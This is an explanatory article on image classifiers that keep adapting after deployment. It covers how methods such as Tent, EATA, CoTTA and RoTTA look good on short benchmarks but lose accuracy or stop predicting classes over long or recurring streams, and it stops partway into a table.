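# Models that keep adapting after deployment: why short tests miss long-run failure

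## What test-time adaptation is and what counts as failure

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives. These inputs are unlabelled, meaning they come without correct answers. An ordinary deployed model keeps the parameters it had at the end of training, whereas an adapting model keeps adjusting some of them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where these methods often recover much of the accuracy that a fixed model loses when conditions change. But the adjustments never stop, and a method that beats the fixed model over a few hundred of them can become less accurate than it over many thousands. For several years, the usual tests were too short to show this.

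A roadside camera might use a classifier trained on clear daytime pictures. Fog, snow and sensor noise at night then change how the objects on the road appear, but the objects themselves are the same as before. This kind of shift is the subject of *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026). The owner could collect foggy pictures, pay people to label them and retrain the classifier, but the camera has to keep working in the meantime. *Tent*, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), gives other practical reasons to adapt using only the model and the incoming pictures. The supplier may have shipped the model without its training data, for privacy or profit. Even if the data is available, reprocessing it on site may take too much computing. The unadapted model may also be too inaccurate to do its job.

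### The adaptation loop

A deployed model receives its inputs as a stream, an ordered sequence of batches. In Tent, the method that gave the 2020 paper its name, each batch goes through the same steps:

1. A batch arrives, say 64 pictures without labels.
2. The model predicts a class for each picture, and those predictions go out to the user.
3. The method computes a loss that needs no labels. Tent uses the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model is confident.
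4. An optimiser moves some of the parameters one small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. The changed model meets the next batch.

After batch Bₜ, the model's parameters are θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ), where A is the update rule. Because θₜ₋₁ was computed the same way, θₜ also depends on every earlier batch. The model makes its predictions for a batch before updating on it, so each update affects only later batches, and no step checks the predictions against the correct answers.

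### What the methods change

Many of the methods leave most of the network alone and work on its normalisation layers. Inside an image network each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some visual feature shows up at each place in the picture. Batch normalisation puts every channel on a common scale. It takes the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over all the pictures in the batch and all positions in them, and computes

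x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β.

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training, while the mean μ and standard deviation σ are measured from the layer's inputs. During training the layer also stores running averages of μ and σ, which a fixed model keeps using after deployment. In fog, these averages no longer match the layer's inputs. Tent discards them, measures μ and σ on each new batch, and uses the entropy loss to adjust γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

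Statistics measured on a new batch are only reliable if the batch is representative. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) point out in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* that a car on a motorway sees mostly other vehicles for long stretches. Statistics from such a batch reflect the motorway as much as the weather.

To measure any of this, researchers need images with known damage, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) supplied in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C dataset applies 15 types of computer-generated corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each comes at five severities, making 75 conditions. Gaussian noise imitates low light, impulse noise imitates bit errors, and the fog is different for every image.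 CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to 10,000 small test images in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100-C applies them to images in 100 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made these datasets to test fixed networks, so they didn't specify an order or duration for the 75 conditions. Anyone testing an adapting model has to choose both, and the choice can change the result.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) reports an average error of 43.5% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity for the source model, which is the trained model left unchanged. Remeasuring μ and σ reduced the error to 20.4%, and Tent, restarted for each corruption, reduced it to 18.6%. Remeasuring these statistics therefore accounted for 23 of the 25 points gained, and learning for fewer than two. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) gives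 equivalent accuracies at that severity, with 56.5% for the source model, 79.6% with remeasured statistics and 81.4% with Tent. Learning helps more on ImageNet-C, where the Tent paper reports an error of 49.9% with remeasured statistics and 44.0% with Tent, averaged over severities.

The split matters for long-run behaviour because changes to γ and β carry over from one batch to the next, while statistics computed from the current batch alone do not. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested their models on Gaussian noise twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between, and the statistics-only method scored 72.46% both times.

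### Starting afresh and carrying on

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent under three regimes on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. When they reset γ and β to their source values after every batch, error on Gaussian noise was 85.4%, slightly worse than the 84.5% that fresh statistics gave with no learning. When they reset the parameters only after all 50,000 images of a corruption, about 780 updates at 64 images each, error fell to 71.6%. So Tent helps only when its updates accumulate. When they never reset the parameters, accuracy fell rapidly after the first three corruption types, eventually to 0%.

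The CoTTA experiments of Wang and colleagues show how misleading the start of such a run can be. They carried Tent's parameters forward through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. On the first, Tent had 37.2% error against the source model's 73.0%. On the fifteenth it had 90.4% against 41.2%. (On CIFAR-10-C the same treatment cost much less, 20.7% average error where the restarted version had 18.6%.)

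Restarting the model for each condition keeps damage from one condition from carrying over into the next. It also requires the model to be told when the condition changes, such as from fog to snow, which a real camera is not. Wang and colleagues note this in their results. In the continual form of the problem, as Maharana and colleagues define it, conditions change without marked boundaries and the model never returns to its source values. Later work has reintroduced resets that don't require this information, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats long-term adaptation as a separate setting.

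### The methods in the long experiments

Eight methods recur in the experiments on long streams. Several use two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student trains on pseudo-labels, which are the teacher's predictions treated as correct answers. Some also have an anchor, which is any term or component that keeps the adapted model close to the source model.

- Tent minimises entropy by adjusting γ and β, with no anchor.
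- ETA, from Niu and colleagues, also minimises entropy, but only on inputs whose predictions are confident and unlike the recent average.
- EATA is ETA plus a penalty for moving important parameters away from their source values.
- CoTTA, from Wang and colleagues, takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly moving average of the student, averages them over altered copies of uncertain images, and returns a small random share of the weights to their source values at every step.
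- RoTTA, from Yuan and colleagues, trains a student on a small store of recent images that it keeps balanced by predicted class, and updates its normalisation statistics slowly.
- AdaContrast, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, corrects each pseudo-label by a vote among similar images and also trains the network to give two altered copies of one image similar internal features.
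- TRIBE, from Su, Xu and Jia (2023), in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, keeps separate normalisation statistics for each class and adds to the teacher and student a third network, with frozen weights, as an anchor.
- ROID, from Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, favours inputs with certain and varied predictions, mixes a little of the source weights back in after each update, and corrects its outputs when some classes become more common.

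Four of the eight methods (EATA, CoTTA, TRIBE and ROID) thus include an anchor. Their designers knew about drift and took precautions against it, so the long tests partly measure how well those precautions work.

### Two definitions of failure

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls a model "collapsed" when its accuracy falls below that of the same pretrained model without adaptation. This definition is useful to the model's owner because it identifies when they would have done better to switch adaptation off.

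In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) use "collapse" more narrowly, to mean that a model has stopped predicting some classes that still appear in the stream. Let Yₜ be the true class of the input at step t and Ŷₜ the predicted class. Under their Definition 1, a model has collapsed from step τ if there is some set of classes S with Pr(Yₜ ∈ S) > 0 while Pr(Ŷₜ ∈ S) goes to zero as t approaches τ. They hold that a model can recover from this state only if every parameter is reset to its starting value. This is better called class collapse, so that "collapse" can refer to the loss of accuracy relative to the source model.

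Collapse and class collapse can each occur without the other. Suppose a stream contains 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and the source model gets 80 of each right. After a long run, the adapted model gets 70 of each right, and its 300 mistakes are spread evenly, so it still predicts every class about 100 times. It has collapsed, since its accuracy has fallen ten points below the source model's, but a monitor that only counted predictions per class would not detect the drop. Now suppose the pictures are so noisy that the source model gets only 40% right. The adapted model gets 60 out of 100 right in nine classes and never predicts the tenth. It has suffered class collapse, even though its accuracy of 54% is 14 points above the source model's. If the tenth class is pedestrians, that failure may matter more to the owner than the gain in accuracy.

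A mild form of the first situation occurs in practice. On slightly brightened CIFAR-10-C images, Guha Majumdar and Saha found Tent 1.14 points less accurate than a source model that was already at least 90% accurate. In a balanced ten-class test, misclassifying every image in one class would lower accuracy by about nine points, so a one-point gap almost certainly comes from scattered extra errors. Tent was less accurate than the source model on 6 of their 75 conditions, and all six were mild.

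Hoang and colleagues report a starker case. They ran each model through the same sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times, in batches dominated by a few classes. ROID's error stayed near 73% on every pass, compared with 43.5% for the source model. By the accuracy definition, ROID had collapsed on the first pass, and it got no worse afterwards, so a short test would have shown that it was the wrong method for that stream. On ImageNet-C, under the same protocol, ROID beat the source model on all 20 passes. Short tests miss failures in which the adapting model does better than the source model early on but worse later.

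### From N updates to 100N

Where the crossing occurs depends on the horizon, which is how long adaptation runs without a reset. The horizon needs to be counted in both updates and inputs because batch size can vary so much. Ten thousand images produce 50 updates in batches of 200, but 10,000 updates in batches of one.

If the roadside camera takes one picture a second, a single CIFAR-10-C condition covers less than three hours of operation, and a single ImageNet-C condition covers about fourteen. Press and colleagues built CCC, a benchmark of 7.5 million images, to expose slow failure. One run covers 87 days, or about 117,000 updates in batches of 64, but an owner might well want the camera to run for years.

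This gap would hardly matter for a fixed model. Its accuracy on N inputs estimates its accuracy on 100N inputs of the same kind, and a longer test only narrows the margin of error. But an adapting model changes as it runs, so the model after 100N updates differs from the one that was tested. Good performance over N updates therefore doesn't by itself show that the model will perform well over 100N.

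An owner might have evidence like Guha Majumdar and Saha's longest run, in which Tent adapted through 256 batches without a reset and did not collapse. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose by two points the second time that noise appeared, so the carried-over learning was still helping. They did not test longer streams. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) extends a CoTTA test to 100 loops of CIFAR-10-C, because a deployed method can face a sequence of any length.

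Even a much smaller extension of the test can change the result. Marsden and colleagues ran the leading methods of the time through the ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, first with 5,000 images of each corruption and then with 50,000. Every method lowered the error in the shorter test, but in the longer one most either degenerated into predicting a few classes or began to make more errors again.

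## What longer tests revealed

The longer of those two tests has 750,000 images, all at the highest severity, so a model that adapts in batches of 64 makes about 11,700 updates. By 2023 it had become the usual test of continual adaptation at the scale of ImageNet. Press and colleagues, who call it concatenated ImageNet-C, found three faults in it and built CCC to fix them. The test was too short to show whether CoTTA, whose accuracy was still falling when the images ran out, would settle above or below the source model. The corruptions also varied so much in difficulty that a drop in accuracy could mean either a damaged model or just a harder corruption. And each corruption replaced the last one abruptly, whereas dusk, or dust on a lens, comes on slowly.

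### How CCC is built

Every image in CCC has two corruptions, and over time one fades while the other grows. To make the change gradual, Press and colleagues divided ImageNet-C's five severities into finer levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Each condition is written as (c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂), which means that corruption c₁ is applied to the image at severity s₁, followed by corruption c₂ at severity s₂.

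The researchers then measured how hard each condition was by applying it to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs and recording how many ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got right without adapting. There were 210 ordered pairs of corruptions, each with 21 × 21 combinations of severity, so this meant classifying 463 million images.

The results let them plot a route from one corruption to the next along which the source model's accuracy hardly changes:

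1. The run opens with one corruption, at the severity that brings the source model closest to a chosen accuracy. The second corruption starts at zero.
2. Each step either lowers the first corruption by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25, so as to keep the accuracy near its target.
3. At every step the program draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, crops and flips them at random, and applies both corruptions.
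4. Once the first corruption reaches zero, the second takes its place and a new one begins to grow.

For example, when zoom blur gives way to snow, the images are both blurred and snowy for a long stretch, and the source model does about equally badly throughout the transition.

CCC has three difficulty levels, and the source model's accuracy stays near 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Every transition on CCC-Hard takes the longest possible route, with the first corruption falling all the way from severity 5 and the second rising all the way to 5. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds (numbers of images per step) with three random orders of corruptions, for 27 runs in all. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as concatenated ImageNet-C. CCC-Medium at 2,000 images per step is the fairest comparison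 with concatenated ImageNet-C because the two roughly match in difficulty and pace.

### The same methods on both tests

Press and colleagues ran the published methods on both benchmarks with a ResNet-50. These are some of their results, as mean accuracy in percent:

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
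| Fresh statistics, no learning | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

On the shorter test, ETA scores 43.8% against the source model's 18.0%, and its accuracy shows no sign of decline. It also beats EATA by two percentage points, so an owner choosing between the two on that evidence would have picked ETA. But on CCC-Medium, ETA scores 1.1% against the source model's 17.3%.

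CoTTA also passes the shorter test, with 34.0%, but falls below the source model at all three levels of CCC. Robust Pseudo-Labelling, a teacher-student method whose loss is meant to tolerate wrong labels, does the same, scoring 21.8% on the shorter test and 2.7% on CCC-Medium. Tent fails both tests. The shorter one had seemed adequate because it detected failure in Tent, the method people already suspected.

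The fresh-statistics row is a useful baseline for the others. That method has no learned changes to accumulate, and it beats the source model in every column, by ten points on CCC-Medium. ETA also uses fresh statistics, but it lost those ten points along with everything its learning had added.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. If ETA's 1.1% accuracy is an average over the entire run, it can have matched or beaten the source model's 17.3% for at most about 7,500 of the 117,000 updates, since any more would raise the average. Yet ETA did well for all 11,700 updates of concatenated ImageNet-C, so it must then have failed on CCC-Medium after fewer updates than it had handled on the older test. The cause may be CCC-Medium's steady difficulty, since concatenated ImageNet-C mixes its hard corruptions with much easier ones, or it may be that CCC combines two corruptions in one image.

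EATA does well throughout the table, but it does less consistently well when the classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. With ViT-B/16, EATA clearly beats the source model on concatenated ImageNet-C, scoring 44.4% against 40.1%, but falls below it on CCC-Medium, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%.

### Did EATA survive?

Press and colleagues write in their abstract that all but one of the leading methods eventually collapse, the exception being EATA with a ResNet-50. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that all seven current methods collapse. Six fall below the source model with a ResNet-50, and the seventh appears to be EATA with a transformer. The two statements are compatible if the second means that each method collapses in at least one of the settings they tried, as they write in their conclusion.

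EATA failed on more than one transformer. Press and colleagues tested it on nine networks, six convolutional and three transformers. On CCC-Medium, only ViT-B/16 ended up less accurate than its source model. On CCC-Hard, all three transformers did, with one dropping from 22.0% to 8.6%, while all six convolutional networks improved. Raising the weight of EATA's penalty made accuracy worse, so the problem wasn't simply that the anchor was too weak. With ViT-B/16 on CCC-Medium, accuracy was 38.5% at a weight of 2,000, 27.8% at 3,000 and 16.5% at 4,000.

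Lim, Hwang and Lee later reran CCC for *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and EATA's results on the ResNet-50 changed too. EATA scored slightly higher than in 2023 on CCC-Easy (49.52%) and CCC-Medium (39.19%). On CCC-Hard, however, it scored 0.82% against the source model's 1.27%, and it was below the source model in eight of the nine runs.

The two groups ran different versions of EATA. The method uses a sample of images to estimate which parameters its penalty should protect. The official code uses 2,000 clean ImageNet images, but Press and colleagues objected that a deployed method shouldn't have access to these, so they used the first 2,000 images of the stream. They also tried lowering the penalty weight from the default of 2,000 to 100, which had worked best on a separate set of corruptions. This cut accuracy on CCC-Hard from 8.7% to 3.8%, so they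 returned to the default. Lim and colleagues ran every method in Marsden and colleagues' shared codebase. Even the source model's score differs slightly between the two papers (1.5% and 1.27%). Neither group compared the two versions of EATA directly, so the cause of the gap between their results is unknown.

The difference between 0.82% and 1.27% hardly matters by itself, since both models are wrong about 99 times in 100. The drop from the 2023 experiments matters more. In those, fresh statistics alone gave 6.8% on CCC-Hard and EATA gave 8.7%, and nearly all of that accuracy was gone in the 2026 run. The safest reading is that EATA on a ResNet-50 keeps working at the two easier levels, where both papers agree, and that whether it does so on CCC-Hard depends on implementation details.

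ETA's result on CCC-Medium is also less settled than it seemed from the 2023 figure. In the re-run it averaged 19.03%, slightly above the source model's 16.87%, and the nine runs ranged from 3.37% to 28.41%. Only two fell below the source model. These are averages over whole runs, so high accuracy early in a run can hide low accuracy at the end. With regular resets, the same method averaged 39.42% on those runs, so ETA without resets was losing about half of the accuracy it could have reached, even where its average beat the source model's.

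The phrase "all but one" covers only the methods that Press and colleagues tested, and the re-run includes others. With a ResNet-50, ROID stays above the source model at all three levels, as does SAR, an entropy-based method that resets itself when its predictions become extremely confident. Other methods fail as ETA did. CMF, which extends ROID by also letting the stored source weights change, scores almost the same as ROID on concatenated ImageNet-C (48.61% and 48.58%), but on CCC-Hard CMF scores 0.89% and ROID scores 12.48%.

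One long run isn't enough either. Lim and colleagues also ran ROID with ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard, where its accuracy averaged 14.30%, close to the source model's 14.83%, but individual runs ranged from 1.00% to 25.75%. Two runs with the same order of corruptions differed only in speed, and ROID scored 1.00% at 1,000 images per step and 25.10% at 2,000. An owner who tested only on the second stream would have seen an improvement of 11 points over the source model and missed the failure on the first.

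### The recurring test

Hoang and colleagues took a simpler approach. They repeated the 15 corruptions in the same order, because a surveillance camera sees much the same cycle of light each day. This is the 20-pass test that ROID failed on CIFAR-10-C, with a few classes dominating each batch. Hoang and colleagues call each pass a visit. For CIFAR-10-C, a visit contains 150,000 images, so 20 visits contain 3 million, which gives about 47,000 updates at 64 images per update.

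RoTTA should do well here, because Yuan and colleagues designed it for streams in which a few classes dominate at a time. On the first visit, its error is 24.6%, compared with 43.5% for the source model, and a single-pass test would have ended there. Over the next five visits, its error rises to 25.5%, 29.6%, 33.6%, 38.2% and 42.8%. On the seventh it reaches 46.2%, which is worse than the source model, and by the twentieth it is 70.3%. By then RoTTA labels almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane", which is class collapse as well as a loss of accuracy.

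Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern on three other datasets. In one of them, DomainNet, a classifier trained on photographs has to classify clip art, paintings and sketches. The table shows RoTTA's error in percent.

| Dataset | Images per visit | Source model | RoTTA, visit 1 | First visit worse than source | RoTTA, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 150,000 | 43.5 | 24.6 | 7 | 70.3 |
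| CIFAR-100-C | 150,000 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 6 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 75,000 | 82.0 | 68.3 | 7 | 99.6 |
| DomainNet | 72,712 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 4 | 85.3 |

RoTTA's error rises above the source model's after roughly 900,000 images on CIFAR-10-C and fewer than 300,000 on DomainNet. The number of visits is similar because each CIFAR-10-C visit contains more images.

On ImageNet-C, RoTTA improves at first, then gets worse. Its error drops from 68.3% on the first visit to 62.1% on the second and 61.8% on the third. A test that ended there would have shown RoTTA still improving with experience, but four visits later it fell behind a model that never adapted.

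TRIBE's decline is harder to detect with a short test. On CIFAR-10-C it has the lowest error of any method on each of the 20 visits, starting at 15.3% and ending at 18.0%. (PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues designed to withstand this test, averages 22.8%.) TRIBE's error rises by less than three points over 3 million images, and at that rate it would take about 180 more visits to reach the source model's error. But when Hoang and colleagues doubled the test to 40 visits, TRIBE deteriorated clearly in the second half, which they show in a plot without figures for each visit. They had chosen 20 visits as enough to show the gradual decline of existing methods, but that was too short to show how clearly the best performer on this dataset would deteriorate.

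The ImageNet-C figures show why slow early drift is a poor guide to later performance. TRIBE's error was 63.6%, 64.0% and 64.9% on the first three visits. At that rate, it would have passed the source model's 82.0% at around the twenty-ninth visit. It did so at the eleventh, when it reached 85.0%, because the error grew faster over time. It was 96.5% on the twelfth visit and at least 99.8% from the fourteenth onwards.

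### What repeated data shows and what it hides

The recurring test's great advantage over CCC is that the seventh visit contains the same pictures as the first. The source model scores the same on both, so if the adapting model does worse on the seventh, the model must have changed. On CCC, no stretch of the stream exactly repeats an earlier one. Press and colleagues set the difficulty by the accuracy of a fixed ResNet-50, and they found that fixed vision transformers also hold steady on the stream. But some mixtures may still be harder than others for an adapting model, so a brief dip on CCC is difficult to interpret. The recurring test is also easy to set up, since an owner with a day of recorded footage can play it through the model repeatedly without building anything like CCC's tables of difficulty.

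Two further tests by Hoang and colleagues count against repetition as the cause of RoTTA's decline, which matters because a camera on a real road never sees exactly the same day twice. In the first, they shuffled the order of the corruptions on every visit, in three trials on each of three datasets, and RoTTA declined in much the same way. In the second, they ran RoTTA on a CCC stream, which does not repeat. The source model's error on this stream was 83%, close to its 82% on ImageNet-C. RoTTA's error averaged 85% between updates 6,701 and 13,400, already worse than the source model's, and rounded to 100% from update 33,501. On the recurring ImageNet-C test, RoTTA fell behind the source model on the seventh visit, which covers roughly updates 7,000 to 8,200. RoTTA therefore failed after a similar amount of adaptation whether or not the data repeated, although the comparison is loose because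 the CCC stream had balanced classes and the recurring one did not.

Repeated data can also make a method look safer than it is. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C corruptions for more than 600 passes, or 100 million images, by far the longest of these tests. Tent didn't collapse, but it scored 1.4% on the medium level of CCC, with a thirteenth as many images per run. They concluded that long tests need data on the scale of ImageNet. But CIFAR-10-C has small pictures and only ten classes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of an easier problem.

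Lim and colleagues provide a closer comparison because their test also uses ImageNet. They repeated four of the hardest ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, with 5,000 images of each corruption per visit. ETA's accuracy rose from 30.64% on the first visit to 35.80% on the last, and EATA's rose from 31.31% to 36.35%, while the source model got 3.08%. Both methods did much better than the source model on this test, but worse than it on CCC-Hard in the same paper. Despite its 20 visits, the test contains only 400,000 images, little more than half of a single pass through concatenated ImageNet-C.

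The mix of classes in each batch matters too. Wang and colleagues had already repeated a sequence of corruptions ten times when they introduced CoTTA and saw no sign of trouble, but Hoang and colleagues point out that the classes in that test were evenly mixed. On recurring ImageNet-C, with all 15 corruptions and a few classes dominating each batch, EATA did worse than the source model. The recurring test may therefore expose failure largely because its batches are uneven, and an owner who copied only the repetition could miss the failure.

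CCC adds variety by continually presenting combinations of corruptions that are new to the model, so a method can't pass by settling into one short cycle. But the types of corruption still repeat. On CCC-Medium, a transition takes about 34 steps, so at 2,000 images per step a run contains around 110 transitions among at most 15 types, and each type comes back several times. Lim and colleagues list only four types for CCC-Easy: three kinds of noise and a change of contrast. The photographs repeat as well. There are only 50,000, so a run uses each one about 150 times, with a different crop and different corruption. Like the recurring test, CCC keeps changing the corruptions but never introduces new objects.

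## Why training for confidence first helps and then harms

Tent, ETA and EATA all use a loss that trains a model to be more confident. Minimizing this loss often raises accuracy for many updates before lowering it.

### What the loss rewards

For each picture, the model gives every class a probability p. The entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the classes and measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a two-class model gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "bus". The entropy is 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. If an update moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.325. It falls by exactly as much if the picture shows a bus, although the model is now more confidently wrong.

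The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one per class. With two classes only the gap z between the logits matters, and the slope of the loss is

dH/dz = −p(1 − p)z.

A step down this slope widens the lead of the class that is already ahead. The slope is zero at an exact tie, steepest when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82, and shallow again near certainty. With more than two classes, the slope for class k is −pₖ(log pₖ + H). A small step therefore raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and lowers the others, and the top class's logit rises most.

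### Inside one Tent update

Tent can change the logits only by adjusting the scales γ and shifts β, which are the same for every picture. The final layer, which turns the network's features into logits, stays fixed. Tent averages the entropy over a batch and works backwards through the layers to calculate how that average would change with each γ and β. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, so γ becomes γ − η ∂H/∂γ. The learning rate η was 0.00025 in the RDumb experiments.

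In a simplified network, two channels feed directly into a two-class output. For one picture, the first channel adds 0.8 to the score gap in favour of "truck" and the second subtracts 0.4, so the network predicts "truck" with a probability of about 0.6. The update raises the first channel's γ because that channel supports the prediction, and lowers the second's because that channel opposes the prediction. The first γ rises by only about 0.00002, but 10,000 such steps would add about 0.2.

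### Learning without correct answers

The original argument for Tent was that models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so raising confidence should improve accuracy. On that view, most of the improvement should come from pictures the model already classifies correctly. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing those pictures.

The researchers split ImageNet's Gaussian-noise pictures, at severity 3, into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. From the adaptation set they removed every picture that the unadapted model got right, about 45% of the total. The model was surest about these pictures, which had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole set. Tent then adapted the model for up to 1,000 updates on the remaining pictures, all of which it had initially got wrong. Accuracy on the other set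 still rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.88 points even when they removed every picture whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. Removing pictures by their entropy instead gave similar results.

This shows that Tent doesn't work mainly by strengthening answers that were right to begin with. Wrong answers may still do harm, since the gain did shrink. The model's answers also change as it adapts, so its answers on some of the remaining pictures may have become correct partway through and helped from then on.

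A better explanation is that an update moves groups of similar pictures together instead of correcting each picture separately. All pictures share the same γ and β, and Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that pictures with similar internal features push the model in similar ways. Whether the update helps depends on where each group ends up.

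### Two phases over 50,000 updates

To follow the groups, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates, using ImageNet-C and two other collections of corrupted ImageNet pictures. They tracked each picture's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. They split each run into two phases at its peak accuracy, which came at different times on different data. The second phase therefore begins when the adapted model is most accurate, and accuracy may fall a long way before the model collapses.

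Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly alike, so the researchers restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes, covering about a fifth of the pictures. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the embeddings into 16 clusters without using labels. They then measured the clusters in two ways.

The Silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters of embeddings are. For each embedding, a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all embeddings. An embedding with a = 6 and b = 8 scores 0.25, and if its cluster tightens until a is 2 while b stays at 8, it scores 0.75. The calculation doesn't use the true classes, so a tight cluster that mixes classes scores well.

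Shift distance measures whether the clusters are in the right place. The researchers computed the average embedding of each class from uncorrupted ImageNet pictures. They then paired each class average with one cluster centre so that the average distance within pairs was as small as possible. The shift distance is that smallest average.

The Silhouette score rose in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so the clusters kept tightening whether accuracy was rising or falling. In the first phase, larger increases in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70), while shift distance barely changed and sometimes fell. In the second phase, shift distance grew, and the more it grew, the more accuracy dropped (correlation −0.79).

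These correlations across datasets can't by themselves show that drift causes the loss of accuracy. One reason to think it does is that the final layer doesn't change, so it keeps the boundaries between classes that it learned from the training data's embeddings. If a tight cluster of correctly classified dog pictures drifts across one of those boundaries, the model gets them all wrong, and the entropy can be just as low as before.

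In an appendix, Press and colleagues compare Tent to expectation-maximisation, a clustering method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres to fit. The points normally stay still, so the centres can settle. Tent moves the points as well, because each update changes the embeddings used for the next predictions. In their simulation of clustering with movable points, the clusters matched the true classes when the centres started in the right places. If the centres started slightly off, the clusters looked good at first but later mixed the classes.

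A model's owner would struggle to measure this drift directly, because calculating the shift distance requires embeddings of images like the training data. The paper instead estimates accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation.

### A failure with two adjustable numbers

In the appendix to *RDumb*, Press and colleagues reproduce both outcomes, lasting success and success followed by failure, in a small model with one batch-normalisation layer and one linear output. Tent could adjust only two parameters, the γ of each input channel.

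The training data were points in a plane, drawn equally from two classes centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The researchers rotated the plane by 45 degrees so that both channels carried information about the class, then trained the classifier with labels. To imitate a change in conditions, they rotated the data by a further 20 degrees and added noise, most of it nearly at right angles to the line between the classes. The noise had a variance of 4 in its main direction in one version of the experiment and 25 in the other, and everything else, including the trained classifier, was the same. Tent then ran for 60,000 steps, using all 300,000 points at every step.

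With a variance of 4, accuracy rose and stayed high. With a variance of 25, accuracy rose at first and then dropped, while the entropy kept falling.

The two γs set the weight of each channel, so changing their ratio rotates the direction along which the model classifies the data. Tent favours directions that put the points far from the decision boundary, because the model is confident there. Directions that separate the classes do this, but so do directions along which noise spreads the points widely. In the noisier condition, Tent rotated the direction until it separated the classes well, then kept rotating it towards the noise. The model became very confident, although by then its predictions depended mostly on the noise in each point.

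Several common explanations for long-run failure don't apply to this example. The conditions never change, the classes are balanced, and every step uses all the data, so no batch is unrepresentative. The model isn't a deep network either. The example shows that the loss can cause this kind of failure, but it covers only two chosen settings, so it doesn't show how much noise a real classifier would tolerate.

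### Why the weights grow late

The two γs can also grow by the same factor, which leaves the direction unchanged. If both double, the gap between the logits doubles for every point. A prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.988, and its entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.066 nats, but the predicted class stays the same. The entropy reaches zero only when the gap is infinite, so further growth always lowers the loss.

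The small model predicts that the adapted parameters of a real network will keep growing. Press and colleagues found this growth in every layer of a ResNet-50 that ran ETA on CCC-Medium without resets, but it became noticeable only after the network had collapsed.

The geometry of the small model suggests why accuracy can collapse before the weights grow large. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the γs, and a moderate change in that ratio can ruin it while both γs are still of ordinary size. Their overall size keeps growing after accuracy is lost, but slowly, because the slope of the loss flattens as predictions approach certainty. A penalty or alarm that responds only to large weights would therefore come too late to prevent the damage.

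A logit can grow without any parameter becoming unusually large, because a picture's features can turn towards one class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists inflated logits as one of two shortcuts that lower entropy without useful learning. The other is pushing every picture's logits towards the same dominant class.

### Predictions that start out skewed

That second shortcut is easier to take when the model already favours one class. Nielen and colleagues compared how often a ResNet-50 predicted each class before and after entropy minimisation. Two of their cases use ImageNet-C. In the other two, a model trained at one hospital classifies patches of breast tissue from another as normal or tumour. The table gives percentages for the class the model over-predicted most.

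| Data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
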